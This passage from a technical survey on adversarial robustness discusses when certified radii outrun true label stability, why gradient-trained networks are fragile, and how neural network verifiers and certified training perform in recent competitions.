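The researchers then tested a network with a certificate of radius 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test digits. It returned the original label for 96% of the program's images at that radius, but its labels matched the people's on only 63% of these images and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof of stability was sound, but the published figure of 87% rests on the assumption that the original label is right throughout each ball, and for many of the altered digits it no longer was.

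People changed their labels at a distance of 0.3, which is less than 0.369, half the gap that Yang and colleagues measured in MNIST. The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of images. MNIST contains centred, straightened digits that are almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues remark that even an infinite dataset of this type might not include their altered digits. The separation may well be 0.737 among the images in the dataset, but it is at most 0.3 among all the images that people can read as digits.

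The separation between classes depends on which inputs are counted. If every point in the input cube had a label, the separation would be zero, because the label must change somewhere on the straight line from an image of a 3 to an image of a 5, and points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close. Classes can have a gap only if the space between them contains only unlabeled inputs, such as noise or unreadable shapes. Counting only clean data widens this gap, but a certificate covers the whole ball around a training point, including any readable digits in it that the dataset omits.

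The same problem appears in colour photographs at larger radii than experimenters usually test. According to studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite, changes of 25/255, about 0.098, can reliably mislead people who label CIFAR-10 images. That is below 0.106, which is half the measured gap, and far below the average nearest-neighbour certificate at a training image, which is about 0.24. Many of those certificates therefore probably cover images that people would label differently. At the usual 8/255, nothing in these studies shows that labels change, so a constant label is a plausible but unproved assumption.

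The size of the ℓ2 change needed to alter the true label depends on the size of the object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of length 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible. A classifier whose prediction stays constant under every change of that length must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image. A much smaller change can remove an object that fills only a few pixels.

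A smaller certified radius avoids false claims inside the ball, but training for that radius can still cause errors outside it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist ℓ∞ changes of various sizes and compared them on the digits that people had relabelled. Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with the people less often, and even those trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The trained networks seem to rely on features that predict the training labels but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly varies under small changes.

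Some images have no definite label even before they are altered. MNIST digits are mostly clear. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The pictures labelled both cat and dog may be less clear. If a training image is ambiguous, its label is one person's choice, and a certificate extends that choice to a neighbourhood where other people would have chosen differently.

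### Thresholds in tables and reversals in text

In tabular data, the true label often depends on a threshold. Suppose a clinic records temperatures to a tenth of a degree and orders a test for every patient at 38.0 °C or above. The closest records with different true labels are then 37.9 and 38.0, so the separation is 0.1 °C. A classifier can give the correct label within a given distance of every record only if that distance is below 0.05 °C, which is smaller than the thermometer's resolution.

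However, a certificate at one training point requires only the distance from that point to the nearest change of label, not a separation for the whole dataset. For a patient at 36.5 degrees, that distance is 1.5 degrees. If the rule is known, we can compute this distance and limit the certified radius to it, so this is one of the few cases in which the assumption about the true label can be checked. If the rule is unknown but has a single threshold, the records show only that the threshold lies between the nearest readings on either side of it.

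Tramèr and colleagues use a threshold rule to show how a robust classifier can learn the wrong feature. In their artificial task, the sign of one feature, which is always +½ or −½, determines the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and almost always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature would have excellent test accuracy and certified accuracy, because it is nearly perfect on that data and its prediction stays the same under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.99. But a change slightly larger than ½ can reverse the sign of the first feature and with it the true label.

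Tabular data also requires a choice of units. If ages are divided by 100 and incomes by 100,000, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 allows changes of up to one year in age and 1,000 in income. With other scales, the same radius covers a different set of people, so whether the true label is constant within it may depend on the scaling.

In text, changing one character can reverse the meaning. Replacing one letter turns "The ending is now convincing", which praises a film, into "The ending is not convincing", which criticises it. If both are possible inputs, a classifier whose answer never changes when one letter is replaced must be wrong on one of them. Such pairs are not hard to produce. Tramèr and colleagues mention a project in which people made minimal edits to documents to change their labels.

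### Counting edits

Brau and colleagues define local robustness for any distance between inputs. For text, a common choice is the Levenshtein distance, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Because this distance is always a whole number, the condition for a robust classifier changes slightly. A classifier can be right within one edit of every text only if texts with different labels are at least three edits apart. If two such texts were only two edits apart, some third text would be one edit from each.

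Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute such certificates for a simple network. It turns each character into a vector, combines neighbouring vectors in a sliding window, adds up the results over the whole text and calculates the class scores from the sum. The certificate comes from a bound on how much one edit can change the scores:

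1. The researchers extend the Levenshtein distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them.
2. From the weights of each layer, they compute the largest factor by which the layer can stretch this distance.
3. The product of these factors is a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much a single edit can change the gap between two class scores.
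4. The certified radius is the smallest gap between the winning score and a rival's, divided by the corresponding G and rounded down. A gap of 2.7 × G therefore certifies two edits.

For each collection of texts, the table shows the version of the network with the most certified answers at one edit. All figures are percentages of the texts tested, which numbered 50 for Fake-News and 1,000 for the others.

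| Texts | Correct | Certified for 1 edit | Certified for 2 edits | Correct under attack with 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news items) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 98.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

The certificates are loose. For AG-News, the researchers also tried every text one edit away and found that the network was robust and correct on 62.1% of the items, but they could certify only 38.8%. Training for certificates also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, ordinary training of a similar network gave 86% to 89% correct answers but no certificates. *CERT-ED* (2024) obtains a certificate for the same three kinds of edit from a classifier that averages over randomly altered copies of the text. In its proof, the worst case is when every edit is a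 replacement, as in the sentences about the film's ending.

Earlier certificates for text covered narrower sets of changes. Some allowed only replacing words with listed synonyms, and others only replacing a character with its neighbour on an English keyboard. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that a single keyboard slip can turn an SST-2 sentence into at most 206 others, while a single edit of any kind can turn one into as many as 33,742. Only the unrestricted edits include changing "now" to "not", because W and T are not neighbours on the keyboard and the two words are not synonyms.

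Choosing a distance therefore means assuming that certain changes preserve the label. A synonym certificate depends on the list containing only words that preserve the label, and it does not cover typing errors. An edit certificate covers typing errors, but some texts in its ball may differ in meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the texts they could certify were longer on average (259 characters against 228 for AG-News), and suggest that one edit probably changes the meaning less in a longer text. This is plausible, but they measured only the network's answers and did not ask people to label the edited texts.

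Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any input, because the nearest example would always have the right label. In the other direction, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance that is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others. A certificate near a training point requires only the much weaker condition that the true label stays constant within ε of that point, but no general method establishes even that from the training data alone.

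## Why trained networks stay fragile where a robust classifier exists

If the classes are separated, a robust classifier exists, but training may not find it. Many networks classify the training points correctly, and the training method determines which one is learned. For some simple networks and data, researchers have proved that training produces a fragile one.

### Directions that lead off the data

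The manifold hypothesis, a common model of image data, treats each class as a smooth surface of m dimensions inside the d-dimensional input space. The codimension, d − m, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, but a two-dimensional surface in the space of CIFAR-10 images has codimension 3,070. Since every training point lies on one of these surfaces, the training loss does not depend on the network's outputs anywhere else.

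The consequence is easiest to see when the surface is flat. Suppose that all training points lie in a linear subspace, and that a two-layer network computes the score

F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ holds the d weights of hidden unit j. A gradient step changes wⱼ by a weighted sum of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace. The part of wⱼ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect at any training point, but it changes the score as soon as an input leaves the subspace.

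The effect can be large. Suppose the starting weights are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, the h hidden units have fixed output weights vⱼ of ±1/√h, and half of the units are active at x. The steepest slope perpendicular to the subspace is then about √((d − m)/(2d)). If m is much smaller than d, the slope is about 0.7, so an input with a score of 1 is only about 1.4 from the decision boundary, however far apart the classes are. For comparison, an input with 3,072 values of typical size 1 has a length of about 55.

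In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove that two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace are vulnerable to small perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. They also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can make the network more robust to these perturbations. The penalty helps because at every step it shrinks the perpendicular part of the weights, which training would otherwise leave unchanged.

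*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* reports experiments with curved data, in which the two classes were concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Each circle had 1,000 training points. As the codimension grew, ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to fool, although the circles stayed the same. In codimension 1, 88% of the attacks pointed within 10 degrees of the perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% of the attacks did, but so do nearly all random directions in such a space, so the 93% is not evidence that attacks point that way more often than chance.

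### Balls around training points

One remedy is adversarial training, which searches a ball around each training point for inputs that fool the network and trains on those too. A certificate at a training point also covers a ball around that point. In high codimension, these balls can cover the whole data surface and still miss almost all of the space near it.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* compares such balls with the nearest-neighbour rule, whose certificate was derived in the previous section. Each of two classes fills a bounded, flat m-dimensional surface, and the two surfaces are parallel and a distance of 2 apart. The classifier should be right at every input within ε of either surface, where ε is below 1. Let δ be the largest distance from any point on a surface to the nearest training point on that surface. An input at height ε above a surface can then be as far as √(ε²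 + δ²) from the nearest training point of its class.

- A classifier that is known to be right only within distance 1 of each training point needs √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²). The balls cannot be larger than half the separation.
- The nearest-neighbour rule needs this distance to be less than the distance to the other piece, which is at least 2 − ε. This allows any δ below 2√(1 − ε).

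The number of training points grows like δ^(−m), so the first classifier needs about (2/√(1 + ε))^m times as many as the nearest-neighbour rule, which is at least 2^(m/2). For ε = 0.5 and m = 20, the factor is about 18,000. The nearest-neighbour rule needs fewer points because the region it assigns to each one stretches far off the surface, while a ball extends equally in all directions.

The paper also proves that, for a two-dimensional surface of total area A in d-dimensional space, balls of radius ε around n training points fill at most 2πnε²/(dA) of the volume within ε of the surface. Its experiment used two squares with sides of length 20, a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points. Every point of the squares was within 1 of a training point, but in 3,072 dimensions the balls of radius 1 fill at most 0.12% of the volume within 1 of the squares.

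The training does not require the network to be right outside the balls, though it may be. On the squares, even after adversarial training with radius 1, the network still made errors at distances below 1 from test points, and the errors moved closer as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 points helped, but the network remained less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule with 450 points. By the inequality above, that rule is right everywhere within 0.75 of the squares.

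The results on MNIST were more mixed. The nearest-neighbour rule still classified 78% of digits correctly after ℓ∞ changes of 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. But those changes were designed to fool the network, and a different attack designed to fool the nearest-neighbour rule did so without fooling the network.

### What gradient training selects

Fragility can also arise when the training points span the whole input space. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, trace it to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on two-layer ReLU networks with two standard loss functions.

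By an earlier theorem that they use, once the loss is low enough for every training point to be on the right side, the network's parameters θ converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢF(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training thus tends towards small weights for a given margin. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a distant boundary. For a network they need not.

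Take d training points, each with the value √d in its own coordinate and 0 in all others. Half of them have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per training point, give every point the correct score of +1 or −1:

- In the robust network, unit i outputs max(0, 2xᵢ·x/d − 1). At xᵢ only this unit is active, and the region where any other unit switches on is √d/2 away. No shorter change can flip the answer.
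- In the fragile network, unit i outputs max(0, xᵢ·x/d). Its weights are smaller, so it is the better solution of the minimisation problem. But at xᵢ every other unit is exactly at its threshold, so a slight move towards all the points of the other class activates d/2 units at once. A change of length 2√2, about 2.8, takes the score from 1 to −1.

For d = 3,072, the robust network withstands changes of up to 27.7.

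Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point has the same weakness if the training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different training points, and c the smaller class's share of the data. If n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), a single vector flips the network's answer at every training point when subtracted from the positive points and added to the negative ones. Its length is at most of order √(d/(c²n)). With about d nearly perpendicular points in two equal classes, this bound is a constant, while a robust network would withstand changes of order √d.

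The vector z is a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. At a stationary point each wⱼ is a weighted sum of training inputs, and the proof uses this in three steps:

1. Every training point has a score of exactly +1 or −1.
2. Subtracting z from a positive training point lowers the input to every hidden unit with a positive output weight, so these units cannot raise the score.
3. The same move raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight. Some of these units may be switched off, so the first part of the move brings them to their thresholds. The rest of it increases their total effect by at least 2, and the score falls to −1 or below.

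Since z depends only on the training data, the same change fools every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width or starting weights. This fits the common observation that an attack on one network often works on another.

In 3,072 dimensions, the limit on n allows 1,024 exactly perpendicular points but only about eight random ones. Vardi and colleagues therefore also trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, where the dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single small change of the predicted form flipped the classification of all of these. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. The researchers trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much longer than usual, to approach the theoretical limit of training.

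### Clusters and new inputs

These results concern the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends them to new inputs and much larger training sets. Its data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each data point is a centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² points, enough to include every cluster.

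Gradient flow then provably leads to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but changing the input by a distance of order √(d/(c²k)) flips the network's answer on almost all of them. Here c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A robust network with only k hidden units exists, and flipping its answer takes a change longer than √d/8.

The reason for this fragility can be seen in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Every typical input gets a score of about 1 or −1, but the slope is about √(k/d) because all k centres contribute to it, so the boundary is only about √(d/k) from the input. In the robust network, by contrast, negative biases switch off every unit except the one for the input's own cluster. The trained ReLU network is not linear, but the proof shows that it remains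 sensitive to all k directions.

The nearest-neighbour rule avoids this weakness. If σ = 1/√d, each cluster has a radius of about 1, and the distance between clusters is of order √d. Both the rule and the trained network classify new inputs correctly, but only the rule requires an input change of order √d to flip its prediction.

We can learn little from the theorem about networks at the scale of CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072, its assumptions allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are perpendicular and σ = 1/√d. For nine clusters, √(d/k) is about 18, which is larger than the √d/8, or about 7, guaranteed for the robust network. With σ = 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. The theorem proves that training can miss a robust solution, but not that this is why image classifiers are fragile.

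Changing the hidden units can reverse the result. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) study similar clusters but raise the ReLU's output to a power, and they find that gradient flow then leads to a network that is both accurate and robust. The example with one training point per coordinate shows how a power can help. If the fragile network squares each unit's output, the change of length 2√2 still adds 4/d to each of d/2 units before squaring, but the squares of these amounts add up to only 8/d. The shortest change that reaches the boundary now has length √(d/2), or 39 for d = 3,072. This is half the distance between two training points, so no classifier can require a longer change at every training point.

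### Why random noise misses nearby errors

In high dimension, adding random noise to a training point many times and checking whether the answer changes rarely finds nearby errors. A random change of length r moves the input only about r/√d along the direction that leads to the boundary, which is 1.8% of r for d = 3,072.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate the chance of success. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from the input, a uniformly random point in the ball of radius r > ε is on the other side with probability at most

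½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

For d = 3,072 this is about 10⁻¹⁹² when r = 2ε and 10⁻⁷ when r = 10ε.

An accurate classifier can be vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes at almost every input, even when larger random noise rarely causes an error. In the simplest case, each class evenly fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 0.2 apart, and the classifier draws a flat boundary halfway between them. In 3,072 dimensions, it misclassifies at most about one input in 10 million, although the balls overlap heavily. A change of length 0.2 can fool it on all but about one input in 10 million, yet random noise drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 causes an error at most 0.1% of the time.

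If the classes meet at the boundary with no gap, typical inputs are only about 1/√d from it, where d is the input dimension, and random noise causes errors at a rate that does not vanish as d grows. A gap between the classes therefore makes errors harder to find by chance.

Sutton and colleagues tested image networks by attacking each image along a single direction. If the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length. All figures in the table are percentages of test images. The random columns show the percentage that were attackable and had their answer altered by at least one of the 2,000 changes.

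| Images | Correct | Attackable | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 66.5 | 97.1 | – | – | 1.4 |

The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguish two classes. These networks' results on training images were almost the same. On CIFAR-10, 91.9% of the training images were attackable, so training on an image did little to protect the network near it.

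If the attack's length is taken as ε, the formula predicts that 2,000 random changes per image, each ten times that length, would flip about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they flipped 40%. One likely reason is that the attack searched in only one direction and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 0.6 times the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce at least one flip about half the time. The random test therefore works better than the formula suggests when r is much larger than ε, but it still misses nearly all the vulnerable images at twice the attack's length.

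Adding noise during training did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, even large amounts of random noise left the networks almost as easy to attack and considerably reduced their accuracy.

### Size and smoothness

A small network may be unable to fit its data without being steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant K of order at least

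√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The law has four main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and the function fits them more closely than the noise level allows for an honest prediction.
- The inputs have a typical length of about 1 and come from distributions with an isoperimetric inequality like that of the sphere.
- The function's output depends smoothly on its parameters.
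- The parameters are of moderate size.

The law follows from counting functions. On such inputs, the output of any fixed function with Lipschitz constant K varies by only about K/√d around its average. The chance that the function matches the noise in n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/K²), up to constants. With p parameters there are roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them can be expected to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/K², which means K must be at least about √(nd/p).

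For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the product nd is about 154 million. The law then requires K to be of order 55 for 50,000 parameters, 12 for a million and 3.9 for 10 million. Lowering K to 1 requires about 154 million parameters, or d per training point. These values depend on the inputs having length 1 and omit an unknown constant. A large K also does not imply that the function is steep near the training points.

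Photographs probably do not meet the assumptions. Most labels in image collections are not random, and in the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, some sets grew far more slowly than isoperimetry on a cube would require.

Robustness can require a more complicated boundary even when the labels are clean. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* gives a lower bound for ReLU networks on two concentric spheres, based on the number of flat pieces needed to separate them. For radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, by this argument, a network needs at least about 10⁴² regions on which it is linear to separate the spheres, and at least about 10¹⁸² to be robust with radius 0.1. (The printed formula gives larger numbers because it uses the wrong radius for one of the spheres.) These bounds do not rule out networks of ordinary size, since a single layer of 1,000 ReLU units can divide the space into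 about 10³⁰⁰ regions.

A large network may therefore be necessary for robustness but is not sufficient. Frei and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any number of hidden units, so on their data gradient flow leads to a fragile network even when it has far more parameters than the law of Bubeck and Sellke requires.

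## Proving robustness by analysing a trained network

Testing random noise around an input rarely reveals nearby errors, so a verifier analyses the network's weights instead. Because the weights determine the network's output everywhere, the verifier can prove properties that hold for every input in a ball around the original, but this requires a lot of computation.

### A network as a list of constraints

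To prove that an answer cannot change, a verifier describes a hypothetical counterexample and shows that it cannot exist. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, such an input would have to meet these conditions:

- each input value is within ε of its original value;
- each hidden unit receives the weighted sum z that the weights prescribe;
- each unit outputs h = max(0, z);
- the rival label's score is at least as high as the original label's.

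If no input meets all of them, the rival cannot win anywhere in the ball.

Everything in this list is linear except the ReLU. Suppose that z stays between l and u throughout the ball. If l is at least zero, the unit always outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it always outputs 0. Such a unit is stable and causes no difficulty. An unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, can be on or off. The verifier can express this with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

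h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for such programs. With k unstable units there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off, so most of the work in verification goes into avoiding trying them all.

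### Two neurons

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Let G = 1 + h₁ − h₂ be the score of the class predicted at the original input minus the score of the competing class. The original input is (0, 0), where G = 1. The classifier is robust in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around this input if G stays positive whenever both coordinates are between −1 and 1.

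Interval bounds take the least computation. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between −3 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The worst case is h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, which gives G ≥ −1. This bound is negative, so it does not prove robustness. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same inputs, so it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ even though no single input produces both.

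A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For h₂, the upper line runs from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. For h₁ we need a lower line, and h₁ ≥ α(2x₁ + x₂) holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together they give

G ≥ (2α − ½)x₁ + (α − ½)x₂ ≥ −|2α − ½| − |α − ½|.

The bound depends on the slope α. With α = 1 it is −2, which is worse than the interval bound, and with α = 0 it is −1. The best choice, α = ¼, gives −0.25. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes in large networks by gradient ascent.

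The bound is still negative, although the network is robust on this ball. At the input (−0.5, 1), the second unit outputs 0.5 and G is 0.5, but the upper line allows an output of 1.25, which would make G −0.25. The relaxed problem therefore contains a counterexample that the network cannot produce. In a deep network this slack accumulates, because each layer's ranges are computed from those of the previous layer.

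Now split on the second unit and treat its two states separately:

1. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and G = 1 + h₁, which is at least 1.
2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. With α = ½ as the slope for h₁, G ≥ 1 + ½(2x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − x₂ = 1 − x₂/2, which is at least 0.5.

Every input in the ball belongs to one of the two cases, so G is at least 0.5 throughout the ball and the answer cannot change. This bound is exact because G equals 0.5 at (−0.5, 1).

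The choice of unit also matters, because splitting on the first unit would leave the bound at −0.25 in both cases unless the verifier also recalculated the range of x₁ + x₂ in each. Splitting repeatedly and computing a bound for every case is called branch and bound. A case with a positive bound is finished, and the verifier splits the others again. It can stop early if it finds a real counterexample.

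### What NP-completeness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. As Brau and colleagues recount, the proof links verification to the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

A network can encode a logical satisfiability problem. Let inputs between 0 and 1 stand for logical variables. The condition "a or b or not c" needs one unit, max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. Two more units per variable can compute the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of these quantities can reach zero only if the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that always determines whether such a network can output zero therefore solves every satisfiability problem. No known method does this in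 time polynomial in the size of the formula.

This means that, unless a famous conjecture is wrong, every exact verifier will take impractically long on some networks. It does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and it does not apply to incomplete methods, which may leave a case undecided. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas were satisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100 cases, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible settings.

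Verifiers have also become much faster on ACAS Xu, a well-known test. It consists of 45 small networks, with 300 hidden units each, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Early attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

### How large a network can be

In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%), proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved cases. Its developers produced it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 sets of problems. For the previous year, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main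 sets.

The 94% figure is weak evidence of performance on image classifiers. Almost a third of the cases concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those cases. Other cases concern power grids, databases or aircraft control. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image networks.

| Network and images | Parameters | Input values | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
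|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

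The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, a standard image network from 2014, is by far the largest in the table, and every case was solved, from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and the changes are limited to 1/255, a single storage step, but more than a third of their cases remained undecided. Transformers contain products and exponentials as well as ReLUs, so a verifier has to use looser approximations. For the traffic signs, the radius ranged from 1 to 15 storage steps, and no verifier proved any of the cases.

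These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the organisers and proposers selected the cases. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a simple linear relaxation can already certify, and the transformer set also excludes images on which a strong attack succeeds. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then a linear relaxation without any splitting, shows how much the selection and the method matter. It produced 544 proofs over the whole main part, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved 120 cases on one set of malware classifiers, where the winner proved 121, but none on the CIFAR-100 set.

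In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers in a kind of binary search on ε to find the largest radius that a verifier can prove at each image. This worked well for small networks trained on handwritten digits. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to determine the radii precisely. They add that current verifiers do not scale to the largest networks in use, which can have billions of parameters.

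### Training a network that is easier to verify

Certified training changes the network so that simple bounds are enough to prove robustness. Each training step uses interval bounds to find the worst scores that could occur in the ball around a training image, then reduces the loss at those scores. These bounds cover every input in the ball, whereas the attack used in adversarial training can miss an error.

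In the two-neuron network, suppose that training reduces the weight of the second unit from 1 to 0.4, so that G = 1 + h₁ − 0.4h₂. The interval bound rises from −1 to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which proves robustness without any relaxation or splitting. But the original network was already robust on this ball, so only the proof required the change. The change also makes the network less sensitive to the second unit everywhere, including at inputs where that unit helps to tell the classes apart, which is why certified training tends to reduce accuracy.

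One remedy is to train on a mixture of the interval loss and the loss under attack. The mixture permits networks that interval bounds alone could not certify, and a stronger verifier is then needed to certify them. Kaulen, who contributed a set of difficult problems to the 2026 competition, used this method to train six convolutional networks. He describes the results as state of the art, and Ladner and colleagues list these figures for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

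| Images and largest ℓ∞ change | Network | Correct | Certified and correct | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

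At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, only 35% of images are both correctly classified and certified, and accuracy without an attack falls to 57%. The adversarially trained network in the concentration measurements described earlier classified 87% of images correctly without an attack and 47% under attack at the same radius. However, the 47% is an upper limit on that network's robust accuracy, while the 35% is a proven lower limit for the certified network.

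The timeouts make some comparisons impossible. At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if all its undecided images were robust, its accuracy would rise to 74.6%, while the standard network's could reach at most 72.6%. The timeouts also take a lot of computing time. If the standard network had the same timeout rate on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the undecided cases alone would occupy one machine for 38 days.

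For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 cases from these networks, 18 of which had timed out in his own tests. The best verifier solved 38 of the 60, and SuperSimple proved none. So a network trained partly for certification can still be hard to verify. Adversarial training alone adds to the difficulty. Bosman and colleagues found that it makes networks more robust but generally increases the computation needed to verify them.

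Progress at larger radii may have stalled. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods based on interval bounds after tuning them more systematically. Early methods performed much better than their original papers reported, and some are still among the best at larger radii. The paper recommends training networks that can be verified quickly, rather than repeatedly extending time limits to certify a few more images.

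### Differences between random seeds

A comparison of training methods can also mislead if it includes only one network per method. Training starts with random weights and uses the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed alone changes the number of certificates.

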